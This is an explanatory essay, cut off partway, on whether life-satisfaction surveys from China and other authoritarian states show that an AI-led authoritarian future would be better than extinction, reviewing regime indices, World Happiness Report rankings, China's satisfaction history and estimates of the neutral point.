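# Life satisfaction under authoritarian rule as evidence about authoritarian futures

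## What is the argument from life satisfaction to authoritarian futures?

People in China and several other authoritarian states tell survey researchers that they are fairly satisfied with their lives. Some people treat these answers as evidence about the long-term future. The argument from life satisfaction to authoritarian futures is that if most lives under authoritarian rule are worth living now, then a future led by an authoritarian state with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would probably contain lives worth living too, and would be far better than human extinction.

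The argument matters for deciding how fast to develop AI. If American companies slow down to make their systems safe, China may take the lead. If they race to stay ahead, developing AI faster and less cautiously than they otherwise would, they may raise the risk that somebody builds a system that escapes human control and kills everyone. How much of that risk is worth taking to keep China from leading depends partly on how bad a Chinese-led future would be for the people in it.

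Americans argued publicly over this choice in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow progress. Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Donald Trump against the idea. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued for racing because a moratorium would erase the United States' competitive edge over China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese advisers have given Americans little reason to expect China to slow down too. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that December, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

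Katja Grace (2026), by contrast, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure nobody stops AI too much, and that the harm from overregulation is tiny compared with the harm from underregulation. Grace compares people who resist a halt because development might never restart to someone on fire who won't let anyone put the fire out in case they can never get warm again. Falling behind a rival is one of the harms of restraint, so on this view it is also small compared with the harm from underregulation.

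Joel McGuire, who studies subjective wellbeing at the Happier Lives Institute, raised a similar problem about war in *Has Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Changed Your Mind?* (2023). He asked how bad authoritarianism is, given that life satisfaction does not differ much between China and democratic Taiwan. If annexation by China would lower Taiwanese life satisfaction only a little, it is hard to say what loss of wellbeing would justify a war to prevent it. McGuire found this thought distressing and suspected that it was missing something. The same reasoning counts more strongly against racing, where the risk is extinction, a larger loss than war.

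### The six steps

McGuire's question holds only part of the reasoning. In full it runs as follows.

1. People under authoritarian rule report fairly high satisfaction with their lives.
2. Their reports are roughly true.
3. The scores they give lie above the neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.
4. Satisfaction is a fair guide to how good a life is.
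5. An authoritarian state with advanced AI would treat people at least as well as such states treat them now.
6. So a future under such a state would be much better than extinction.

The argument can fail at any step. Interviewers may never reach the people whom a regime treats worst. Respondents may say they are satisfied because complaining is risky, which political scientists call preference falsification. A score that looks respectable on a scale of ten may still be below the neutral point. People may be content with very little because they have lowered their standards to fit their circumstances, which is known as an adaptive preference. And today's authoritarian governments depend on workers, soldiers and officials, whom a government with advanced AI might no longer need.

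These failures do not all have the same effect. If respondents hide what they think, the scores carry little information and the lives behind them could be good or bad. If the scores are honest and fall below the neutral point, they count directly against the conclusion. There is also the ordinary weakness of long arguments. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five hold at about one in three. (The conclusion could still be true for some other reason.)

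To get from its premises to its conclusion, the argument must assume that extinction has a value of zero and that good future lives add to the total. Many people doubt this because they see no loss in happy people never coming to exist, and count only how extinction affects those alive when it happens. They therefore give much less weight to the satisfaction of billions of future people.

The argument also depends heavily on what it would mean for China to lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that after the release of ChatGPT, US policy circles took up the idea that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. If so, the loser would have to live on the winner's terms. The LessWrong post *China Derangement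 Syndrome* distinguishes three things people may mean by losing to China: the Chinese government might overthrow Western governments, China's wealth and prestige might lead other countries to copy its institutions, or China might only become strong enough that nobody could overthrow its regime.

The post's author thinks the fear of conquest is unfounded because China has so little history of ideological intervention overseas, but concedes that a European in 1895 could have dismissed American power on much the same grounds. Whether China expands or merely secures its own regime matters a great deal to the argument from life satisfaction. If it only secures its regime, the lives at stake are mostly those of people already under it, and present-day surveys describe those people directly. If one state comes to govern most of humanity, and the result is lock-in (a state of affairs that becomes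 practically impossible to change for a very long time), the argument has to extrapolate from those surveys to people and conditions that nobody has observed.

### Authoritarian and totalitarian states

An authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections and whose government restricts political opposition. A totalitarian state is an extreme case that seeks control over nearly all of its people's lives, not just politics. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, distinguishes totalitarian states by the enforced subservience of the whole population, and lists mass violence, intrusive policing and an official ideology among the usual signs. Its opening example is the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years.

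The standard index of regimes comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four classes. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive and lacks basic freedoms such as expression and association. In an electoral autocracy, as Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026) defines it, citizens may choose among parties but lack the freedoms that would make the choice meaningful, free and fair. In an electoral democracy, the choice is meaningful, free and fair. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the government, and it protects civil liberties.

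China, Vietnam and all six Gulf monarchies are closed autocracies in the 2026 edition, and Russia is an electoral autocracy. V-Dem also scores each country from 0 to 1 on a Liberal Democracy Index. The table gives the 2025 scores, with Denmark, the United States and North Korea for comparison.

| Country | Class | Score | Rank of 179 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Liberal democracy | 0.88 | 1 |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 | 51 |
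| Oman | Closed autocracy | 0.14 | 125 |
| Kuwait | Closed autocracy | 0.13 | 129 |
| Vietnam | Closed autocracy | 0.10 | 144 |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 0.09 | 151 |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 155 |
| Bahrain | Closed autocracy | 0.06 | 157 |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.06 | 162 |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.05 | 167 |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 171 |
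| North Korea | Closed autocracy | 0.01 | 178 |

The classes describe how a state chooses its rulers and are a poor measure of how harsh it is. Russia holds multiparty elections and Vietnam does not, yet Russia scores lower on the index overall because its courts, legislature and civil liberties rate far worse (0.15 against Vietnam's 0.33 on that part). Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-off points between the classes arbitrary in a commentary printed with the report. The two autocratic classes together contain 74 per cent of the world's population, including India and Singapore, so most people now live "under authoritarian rule", in widely varying conditions.

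None of the four classes is "totalitarian", so Oman and North Korea share a label. This matters because 80,000 Hours judges that a totalitarian regime able to last indefinitely could be as bad as extinction, or worse. Chinese satisfaction scores come from a different kind of state, so they count against that judgment only if there is reason to think that China with advanced AI would stay roughly as it is.

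People who favour racing usually compare a Chinese-led future with one led by liberal democracies. According to V-Dem, the United States, the country they want to win, stopped being a liberal democracy in 2025, when its score fell from 0.75 to 0.57. It is still far freer than China on the same index.

### Measures of wellbeing and the neutral point

Researchers ask people three kinds of question about their wellbeing. The first is life evaluation, in which people rate their life overall. In the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and attitudes, respondents say how satisfied they are with their life as a whole on a scale from 1 to 10. The polling company Gallup uses the Cantril ladder, which the psychologist Hadley Cantril devised in the 1960s. Respondents picture a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and say which step they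 are on. The second kind of question is narrower and concerns daily emotion, such as whether people laughed yesterday or felt worried or angry for much of the day. The third concerns sense of purpose, or whether people find the things they do worthwhile.

The same person can answer one of these questions positively and another negatively. A nurse on night shifts may have miserable days and a strong sense of purpose. A factory manager in an authoritarian state may rate life at 8 because it is so much richer than their parents' lives, and still spend part of every day worrying about who is listening. The argument from life satisfaction relies almost entirely on life evaluations. They come closest to the overall judgment of a life that the argument requires, but people who rate their lives highly may still feel bad from day to day.

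A rating also does not show whether a life is worth living unless we know the neutral point, which the questions do not specify. Zero on the Cantril ladder is the worst life a person can imagine for themselves, which might be much worse than no life at all. Five is only the midpoint between that and the best life they can imagine. A respondent who answers 4 may be glad to be alive but think that life could be much better.

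### Two questions that people run together

Whether lives under authoritarian rule are worth living is a different question from how much worse they are than lives in a free society, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in an authoritarian state rate their lives at 6 on average and people in a free one at 7. The gap is one point wherever the neutral point lies. If the neutral point is 5, the authoritarian lives are worth living on average but contain half as much above neutral as the free ones (1 point against 2). If it is 2, they contain four-fifths as much (4 points against 5). If it is 6.5, the authoritarian lives are not worth living on average, while the free lives are. McGuire's comparison of China with Taiwan concerns the gap, and a small gap is compatible with all three cases. Weighing an authoritarian future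 against extinction requires knowing where the neutral point lies.

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Oscar Delaney (2025) tentatively expects average welfare to be fairly high in a future controlled by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Delaney still concludes that an American lead would be better, because a CCP-controlled future would miss most of the value that was possible. Delaney argues that the best futures may require a great deal of further moral progress, which open societies are more likely to make. This argument compares an authoritarian future with the best that a free society might one day become, which surveys of Denmark or Taiwan can't measure.

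Others doubt that the authoritarian future would be worse. In the replies to another forum post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (USG is the US government), one commenter expects China to share the wealth from AI more fairly, and values fair distribution at least a hundred times as highly as American free speech. Other commenters reply that elections, independent courts and a free press give people some means of correcting their government while AI transforms the economy.

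The choice between slowing and racing depends on both answers. If lives under the future regime would fall below the neutral point, that future is worse than extinction, and a country has reason to accept some added risk of extinction to prevent it. If they would be worth living and nearly as good as free lives, racing would gain little and risk extinction. Delaney describes a future between these, in which lives are decent but most of the possible value is lost. In that case, the choice also depends on how much racing raises the chance of the better future and how much it raises the chance of extinction.

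## How satisfied do people in China and other authoritarian states say they are?

The fullest recent comparison comes from the World Happiness Report, which Gallup publishes each year with the University of Oxford and a United Nations network. Despite its title, it ranks countries by life evaluation, not mood. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the chapter containing the rankings, averages each country's answers to the Cantril ladder from 2023 to 2025. Gallup usually questions about 1,000 people a year in each country, so three years give a steadier figure than one. The table shows ten authoritarian states and five countries for comparison. The last column gives the range in which each country's true rank probably lies (with 95 per cent confidence).

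| Country | Regime | Score (0–10) | Rank of 147 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Authoritarian | 6.821 | 21 | 12–31 |
| Saudi Arabia | Authoritarian | 6.817 | 22 | 12–31 |
| United States | Democracy | 6.816 | 23 | 12–30 |
| Taiwan | Democracy | 6.714 | 26 | 18–41 |
| Kazakhstan | Authoritarian | 6.633 | 33 | 24–43 |
| Vietnam | Authoritarian | 6.428 | 45 | 36–55 |
| Uzbekistan | Authoritarian | 6.283 | 53 | 43–65 |
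| Japan | Democracy | 6.130 | 61 | 49–72 |
| China | Authoritarian | 6.074 | 65 | 61–80 |
| South Korea | Democracy | 6.040 | 67 | 55–76 |
| Russia | Authoritarian | 5.834 | 79 | 70–86 |
| Iran | Authoritarian | 5.151 | 97 | 93–103 |
| India | Contested | 4.536 | 116 | 109–127 |
| Egypt | Authoritarian | 3.862 | 139 | 134–141 |
| Afghanistan | Authoritarian | 1.446 | 147 | 147 |

People in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia rate their lives as highly as Americans do. Average ratings in China, Japan and South Korea differ by less than a tenth of a point. Indians rate their lives far lower than Chinese people do, but V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, so it is a poor example of life satisfaction under democracy.

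Taiwan scores 0.64 of a point higher than China, a difference McGuire treated as small. It is small on a scale of ten, but most countries' scores are close together. The 107 countries between the top 20 and the bottom 20 span only 2.4 points, so the gap between China and Taiwan is more than a quarter of that range.

The differences among authoritarian states are much larger. The Emirates score 5.4 points above Afghanistan, while the full range, from Finland (7.764) to Afghanistan, is 6.3 points. Democracies vary widely too. Botswana and Malawi hold competitive elections but score below Egypt. According to Helliwell and colleagues, six factors account for more than three-quarters of the variation across countries and years: income, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to choose what to do with one's life, generosity and perceived corruption. Rich and orderly authoritarian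 states do well on several of these, while poor or war-torn ones do badly.

Authoritarian states are also among both the biggest gainers and the biggest losers. China and Vietnam have each gained about a point or more since 2006–2010. Gallup's *Happiness Rankings Show Stability and Change* reports that Afghanistan and Egypt are among only eight countries that lost more than a point. The Afghan average has dropped by almost 2.7 points since the 2013 edition, and Afghan women now rate their lives at 1.26.

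The first step of the argument, that people under authoritarian rule report fairly high satisfaction, is true of China, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the rich Gulf states, but not of Egypt or Afghanistan. Anyone who predicts fairly high satisfaction under future authoritarian regimes needs a reason to expect those regimes to resemble the first group.

### China since 1990

Reported life satisfaction in China has changed considerably under a single ruling party. *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) draws on six series of surveys from five organisations. Some surveyors asked about satisfaction and others about happiness or the ladder, and they offered between four and eleven possible answers, so Easterlin and colleagues kept the series separate and looked for a common pattern.

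Life satisfaction in China fell during the 1990s, reached its lowest point between 2000 and 2005, and then partly recovered. In the World Values Survey, the longest of the series, the average fell from 7.29 out of 10 in 1990 to 6.53 in 2001, then rose to 6.76 in 2007. Consumption per person grew at least fourfold over roughly the same period. Growth on that scale should have raised satisfaction by between 0.6 and 1 point, judging by how much more satisfied people are in rich countries than in poor ones.

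*Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015*, by Easterlin, Wang and Wang, later extended the World Values Survey figures to 2012, when average life satisfaction was 6.85. That was a real recovery from the low point, but the average was still below its 1990 level by more than sampling error can explain.

The 1990 figure is the weakest part of this evidence. China ranked 18th of 35 countries for satisfaction that year, although it ranked 33rd by income. Easterlin and colleagues defend the figure by noting that every income, education and occupation group averaged above 7, and that people in the Soviet Union, which had similar labour policies, averaged 7.26 shortly before its own transition. But respondents in both countries lived under one-party rule and may have had the same reasons to be careful in their answers. The Chinese survey also took place only a year after the army crushed the Tiananmen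 protests. If the 1990 answers were too high, satisfaction may not have ended the period lower than it began. There is stronger evidence that satisfaction fell in the early part of the period, because every series with figures from before 2000 shows higher satisfaction then than in the years from 2000 to 2005.

### Why satisfaction fell while incomes grew

In 1990 most Chinese city workers had an "iron rice bowl", a job for life in a state enterprise that also provided subsidised food and housing, health care, child care and a pension. Many of these enterprises lost money, and in 1994 the government began to restructure them. Easterlin and colleagues cite estimates that 50 million of the 78 million people in state enterprises lost their jobs in little more than a decade, as did 20 million in urban collectives. Unemployment rose from almost nothing to more than 10 per cent. People who lost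 their jobs usually lost their health cover and pension as well.

Output boomed anyway, because the government moved money and managers from tens of thousands of small, labour-intensive firms to a few thousand large, productive ones. Even people who kept their jobs had reason to worry. In 2002, 48 per cent of Chinese respondents told the Pew Research Center that the economy was bad. Only 6 per cent said so in 2014, even though the economy was growing considerably more slowly by then.

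The Chinese figures alone can't establish that unemployment and the lost safety net caused the fall. The World Values Survey provides only five observations between 1990 and 2012, and the correlations with unemployment and benefit coverage fall just short of conventional statistical significance. Eastern Europe provides better evidence. In six formerly communist countries and regions there, satisfaction fell by an average of 0.91 points after central planning ended, slightly more than in China. Mass unemployment and the loss of guaranteed benefits can explain why satisfaction fell in both cases, but output can't, because it collapsed in these parts of Eastern Europe and soared in China.

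Rising expectations probably explain the rest. As people's incomes grew, they came to want more and compared themselves with neighbours who were also getting richer, which offset much of the satisfaction the extra money might have brought. Easterlin and colleagues also checked inequality, pollution, house prices, life expectancy and people's sense of freedom over their own lives, and none of these followed the same U-shaped path as life satisfaction.

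This history bears on the assumption that an authoritarian state with advanced AI would treat people at least as well as such states do now. China's government made the country richer partly by laying off tens of millions of workers, and satisfaction fell among those who depended on the old system. In response to severe unemployment, the government slowed the layoffs from about 2004 and began to rebuild health and pension coverage, and satisfaction rose again.

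### The rise in Gallup's figures

Gallup's ladder scores for China start much lower. Gallup reports that the average stayed just below 5 from 1999 and was 4.7 in 2010, even though income per person had grown about three and a half times over those years. The average has since risen to 6.07. China Daily (2024), a state-run newspaper, cited the 2024 World Happiness Report as showing that China gained 1.293 points between 2006–2010 and 2021–2023, the sixth-fastest rise in the world.

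This gain is nearly twice the fall of the 1990s. Part of it may come from a change of method, because Gallup used a web questionnaire in China in 2023, unlike in most countries. It is also unclear whether Chinese people are more satisfied now than in 1990, because the World Values Survey figures that Easterlin and colleagues used end in 2012, before most of the rise, and Gallup's ladder has no score for 1990.

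### Why sources disagree about China

Chinese people rank among the happiest in the world, about average, or close to the bottom, depending on the source. The table compares the main results.

| Survey | When | Question | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 1990 | Satisfaction, 1–10 | 7.29 |
| Pew | 2010 | Ladder, 0–10 | 5.85 |
| Gallup | 2010 | Ladder, 0–10 | 4.7 |
| World Values Survey | 2012 | Satisfaction, 1–10 | 6.85 |
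| Imperial College London | April–June 2020 | Satisfaction, 0–10 | 5.1 |
| Ipsos | July–August 2020 | Happy or not, four answers | 93% happy |
| Ipsos | December 2022–January 2023 | Happy or not, four answers | 91% happy |
| Gallup | 2023–2025 | Ladder, 0–10 | 6.07 |

The most flattering results come from Ipsos, a market research company. In its poll of 32 countries at the turn of 2023, 91 per cent of Chinese respondents called themselves happy, the highest share of any country polled, according to the South China Morning Post's *Thanks to family and friends, Chinese are the happiest people*. The 2026 edition of the poll covers 29 countries and no longer includes China.

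Much of the difference comes from the wording. Ipsos asks people whether they are very happy, rather happy, not very happy or not happy at all, with no middle option, and counts the first two answers as happy. Someone on step 5 or 6 of the ladder could honestly answer "rather happy", so a country can have 91 per cent of people happy and an average of 6.07. Other countries show the same mismatch. In the 2026 results (Ipsos, 2026), Indonesia comes first with 85 per cent happy, but it is 87th on the ladder with 5.617. India and Great Britain tie at 72 per cent, although Britons are more than two points higher on the ladder. South Korea, level with China on the ladder, is second from last with 57 per cent happy.

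The results also depend on who is sampled. Ipsos recruits its Chinese respondents online and warns that they are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Gallup aims to represent all adults.

Two polls from 2020 ranked China very differently, probably mostly because they asked different questions. Ipsos found 93 per cent of Chinese respondents happy that summer, the highest of 27 countries, and a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry publicised the result. The American government broadcaster VOA called this misleading in *Is China The Happiest Country in The World?* and pointed to a poll that Imperial College London had helped to run a few weeks earlier. The researchers asked people in 26 countries to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10, and the Chinese average was 5.1, the second lowest. Like the Ipsos poll, this one reached only people with internet access, so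 an online sample can't be the whole reason for the Ipsos result. The pandemic may have eased between the two polls, but a country is unlikely to go from nearly last to first in weeks.

Surveys that ask the same question can still get very different results if they sample different people. Pew and Gallup both asked people in China to rate their lives on a ladder in 2010, and Pew's average was 5.85 while Gallup's was 4.7. Pew's respondents were disproportionately urban, and people in Chinese cities tend to be somewhat more satisfied than people in the countryside.

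The World Values Survey average for 2012 is higher than either. Its scale begins at 1 instead of 0, which raises the number a little, but 6.85 is still equivalent to about 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. People probably give lower answers on the ladder because they compare their lives with the best life they could have. A farmer with a close family and a small income may be satisfied with life and still choose a step well below the top. Culture may also affect how people answer. East Asian countries score slightly lower on the ladder than their incomes and other circumstances would predict, and Helliwell and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect how people there think and talk about their lives.

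Smaller disagreements can come from the choice of years. The Happy Planet Index's *China* (2026) puts Chinese wellbeing at 6.4, or 44th of 147 countries, while the World Happiness Report puts it at 6.07, or 65th. The Happy Planet Index, which compares wellbeing and life expectancy with environmental impact, has used Gallup's ladder in past editions. If it still does, the most likely explanation is that it uses a more recent year than the World Happiness Report's three-year average. The gap of a third of a point looks larger as 21 places because many countries have similar scores.

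Gallup's ladder is the best of these measures for comparing China with other countries, because people everywhere answer the same question and the samples are meant to cover whole populations. The disagreement between surveys is a more serious problem for judging whether Chinese lives are worth living. Around 2010, the Chinese average was below the middle of the scale on one respected survey and well above it on another. A neutral point estimated on one scale therefore can't simply be applied to scores from another, and a percentage of people who say they are happy can't be compared with a neutral point.

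### What people feel from day to day

Gallup combines people's answers about their emotions the previous day into a positive and a negative index, each from 0 to 100. The negative index also covers stress and physical pain. In 2025, the world averages were 70 on the positive index and 31 on the negative one.

China ranks higher on positive emotions than on the ladder. Gallup (2020) reported that Latin American countries made up most of the 2019 list of places where people reported the most positive emotions, and that the only others were Indonesia, China and Denmark. The 2020 World Happiness Report ranked China 94th of 153 countries on the ladder. In 2023, China was also among the countries with the largest gains in the share of people who had learned or done something interesting the day before, according to Spectrum News 13's *Global feelings of positivity return to prepandemic levels,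 Gallup says* (2024).

Chinese people also report a lot of stress. China ranked eighth in the world for daily stress in the Gallup figures summarised in Atlas & Boots' *The world's most stressed countries have been announced*, with at least half of respondents saying they had felt stressed for much of the previous day. The two findings are compatible, since a person can have a stressful day at work and still laugh at dinner.

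In both Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, 12 per cent of people reported a lot of stress, the lowest share in the world. People there have reported little stress for years, perhaps partly because of how the word translates. In Afghanistan the figure was 74 per cent. Afghans also reported record worry and sadness in 2021, at 80 and 61 per cent, and the country's score of 59 on the negative index was the highest in the world, according to Big Think. Two years later, Afghans also reported the fewest positive experiences of any country.

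Emotions and life evaluations agree for Kazakhstan and Afghanistan, which makes it less likely that either country's result is due to the wording of one question. They differ for China, so someone who thinks a good life consists mainly of pleasant days could rate Chinese lives higher than their ladder scores suggest, but would have to weigh the stress against the enjoyment.

Helliwell and colleagues found that richer countries scored higher on the ladder but reported no more positive emotion, after accounting for the five factors other than income. If that holds in future, a state that used AI to make its people rich might raise their ladder scores without making their days more enjoyable.

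### The people below the average

An average of 6.07 could mean that nearly everyone is at 6, or that most people are content and a minority are miserable. The studies of China's transition give some idea of how widely satisfaction can vary.

In 1990, rich and poor people in China reported similar life satisfaction. In the World Values Survey, 68 per cent of people in the top third by income and 65 per cent in the bottom third rated their satisfaction at 7 or more. Easterlin and colleagues found that by 2007 the share was 71 per cent in the top third and 42 per cent in the bottom third, although the national average was still about 6.8.

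Health followed a similar course. In 1990 the share of people who described their health as good or very good differed by only 4 percentage points between the richest and poorest thirds, and by 2007 the gap was 28 points. Unemployment reached almost 20 per cent among people with no more than primary schooling but stayed below 5 per cent among college graduates. People aged 30 to 44 in 1990 had the largest fall in satisfaction of any age group. They had built their lives around the old system, and many had to retire early.

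By 2012 the gap in satisfaction between rich and poor had narrowed considerably, though the poorest third were still less satisfied than in 1990. Gallup's average has risen by more than a point since then. The poor may well have shared in that gain, but the average alone doesn't show whether they did.

China could have respectable average life satisfaction and still have a very large number of bad lives, because it has 1.4 billion people. If one person in twenty were below the neutral point, that would be about 70 million people, roughly the population of Britain. The satisfied majority could outweigh them on the view that good and bad lives simply add up. People who think severe suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness would need to know how far below neutral those lives were, which can't be worked out from an average.

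## At what score is a life worth living?

The Chinese average of 6.07 is good news about Chinese lives only if it is above the neutral point. People can be dissatisfied with their lives and still glad to have them, so the neutral point may be below 5, the midpoint of the scale, even though a life that is neither satisfying nor dissatisfying would seem to be neither good nor bad. In the 2026 ranking, 46 of the 147 countries average below 5, among them India, Nigeria and Ukraine (Happier Lives Institute, *What are the Top 10 happiest countries in 2026?*, 2026). If 5 were the neutral point, the average life in those countries would not be worth living, and doctors who saved a typical patient there would be harming the patient.

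If the neutral point is 0, nobody can have a bad life, not even someone in constant agony, because the scale has no negative numbers. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, consider 0 arguably too low and 5 arguably too high. They add that any number in between avoids both extremes but, unlike 5, lacks a theoretical justification.

### Surveys of the neutral point

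Another approach is to ask people. *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, 2023) reports a small British pilot for the Happier Lives Institute, which asked 128 people recruited online where they would put themselves, from 0 to 10, if they were just as satisfied as dissatisfied with their lives. About 70 per cent chose 5, and the average was 5.30. The pilot also asked 79 of them at what level of satisfaction life would stop being worth living for them, ignoring any effects on others. Almost half answered 0, another fifth answered 1, and the average was 1.26.

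Most of these respondents evidently thought a very dissatisfying life could still be worth living. They may value things other than satisfaction, or expect to be fairly happy from day to day even if they were dissatisfied with their lives overall.

Dupret and Plant collected eight estimates, including these two. The others come from the research organisation IDinsight and from unpublished surveys by Peasgood, Moss and Jamison. The last two surveys used a 0–100 scale, which Dupret and Plant converted.

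| What the researchers asked about | Respondents | Average neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| The step on the ladder at which life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| The satisfaction at which life stops being worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
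| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
| The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The average of all eight estimates is 2.82, but they answer different questions. People who say where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance have not said that life below that point is worthless. "Acceptable" is a higher standard than "better than nothing", since many people would call a damp flat unacceptable but still prefer it to the street. Excluding those two estimates, the other six lie between 0.56 and 2.54 and average about 1.9.

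Policy researchers sometimes draw a line at 5 for a different purpose. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report 2025* (2025) defines a "Happiness Poverty Line" as a satisfaction score of 5 or below, and estimates that about 13 per cent of people aged 16 and over in the UK score that low. These people may need help, but their low scores don't mean they would be better off dead.

Jamison's survey is the most useful for the argument about China. It has more respondents than all the others combined, and 600 of them are Chinese, though Dupret and Plant report only the result for the three countries together. It also asked separately about death and non-existence, which matters because extinction would kill the people alive at the time and also prevent later generations from existing. The two answers differ by only 0.15. Respondents should have set a much higher bar for saving people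 from non-existence if they thought that the plans and attachments of someone already alive could make a life worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting.

The Chinese average is above all eight estimates, though only 0.02 above the highest. It is at least 3.5 points above the six that concern something like a life worth living. So if Chinese respondents answer honestly, the average Chinese life is probably well above neutral. The same is true of the Emirates and Vietnam. Egypt's average of 3.86 is above a neutral point of 2 but below one of 5. Afghanistan, at 1.45, is the only country with an average below 2.

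Only the survey in Ghana and Kenya used the ladder, so these comparisons mix scales. If people give lower numbers on the ladder than on satisfaction questions, as they seem to in China, they would probably also give a neutral life a lower number on the ladder. That would put the Chinese average further above neutral.

Setting the neutral point at 3 instead of 1 makes little difference to a judgment about the average Chinese life, but it could change the judgment about hundreds of millions of people around the world. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters*, cite Gallup data in which one person in six worldwide scores 3 or below.

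### The convention in wellbeing-year calculations

Economists who compare policies by their effect on life satisfaction measure that effect in wellbeing-years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point rise on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year. In *Living long and living well*, Layard and Oparina (2021) use the method to judge countries by how long and how well people live. A common convention multiplies the score by the years, so an extra year at 7 out of 10 counts as 7 WELLBYs. This implicitly puts the neutral point at 0.

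The choice of neutral point has a large effect on the estimated value of saving a life. In Dupret and Plant's example, saving someone who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10 is worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5 and 150 if it is 2.

The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), which informed official guidance but was not itself policy, uses a life satisfaction score of 1 as the neutral point, where people are indifferent between living and dying. The paper uses this figure to convert the health service's measure of healthy years into points of life satisfaction. It assumes that people without health problems score about 8, so a year of full health is worth 7 points. The government valued such a year at £70,158 in 2019 prices, which makes one point worth about £10,000. If the neutral point were 2, one point would be worth about £11,700.

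The officials knew of Peasgood's estimate of 2 but thought it might be too high. They argued that only about 0.01 per cent of people take their own lives, while a much larger share rate their satisfaction at 2 or below. This is weak evidence, because people who find their lives not worth living may still be afraid to die, believe that suicide is a sin, hope to recover, or have children who need them.

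### Why people might give the wrong number

The same motives can affect survey answers. Someone afraid of death may say that even a life at 0 is worth living, because the question brings death to mind. Someone who believes that life is a gift from God may give the same answer, however miserable the life. Religion might help to explain why respondents in Ghana and Kenya gave the lowest figure in the table, though that sample was small and they were asked a different question.

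Duties to others are hard to exclude from people's answers. Samuelsson and colleagues told respondents to disregard them, but concede that they may not have managed to. The German Socio-Economic Panel (2022), a long-running household survey, gave no such instruction when it asked people at what score they would rate their own lives as "not worth living", so a mother of three could reasonably have answered with her children in mind.

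Samuelsson and colleagues also caution that respondents may have imagined a temporary bad period instead of a whole life at the stated level, and that some may have felt it was wrong to call any life not worth living. The pilot included a version of the question that specified "for the rest of your life", but only 49 people answered it, too few for a detailed result.

All these effects would push the surveyed neutral point down, so the true one could be higher than 1 or 2. But the surveyed point could also be too high, because nobody in the pilot rated their own life at 0 or 1, so respondents were judging lives they weren't living. People who imagine a severe disability often expect it to be worse than those who have it say it is, and respondents may similarly overestimate how bad life is at a score of 1.

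Some people reject any attempt to name a neutral point. One reader who commented on *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* had suffered constantly from a chronic illness for years, and was troubled by the assumption that the worst wellbeing imaginable is worse than not existing. Someone pointed out in reply that health systems and charities have to choose between lengthening lives and improving them anyway. Their spending will imply a neutral point even if they refuse to name one.

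On another view, being alive is good in itself, apart from anything a life contains, so even a rather miserable life could be worth living. *The Neutrality of Life* argues against this. If the value of merely being alive keeps growing with time, then a long enough life without pleasure, knowledge or any other good would be better than a good human life. If it doesn't, then a very short life of pure suffering could be worth living, because the value of being alive would outweigh the pain. Neither result is plausible, so it is better to judge a life by the goods and evils in it.

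### Do people in different countries mean the same thing by a 6?

To find out whether Chinese people's lives are worth living, we only need to know where they would put a neutral life on the scale. If they all add a point to their own scores out of politeness, they will probably add one to the neutral life too. Comparing their lives with American ones requires more, because a 6 has to mean the same thing in both countries.

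Average scores in East Asia could understate how satisfied people are. Psychologists have found that culture affects whether people prefer the middle of a scale or its ends, and East Asians have a reputation for preferring the middle. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese respondents give answers a fifth closer to 5 than equally satisfied Americans do. The Chinese average of 6.07 would then correspond to an American 6.34, which would close more than a third of the gap between the two countries. Very unhappy people would also look less unhappy, because an American 1 would become a Chinese 1.8.

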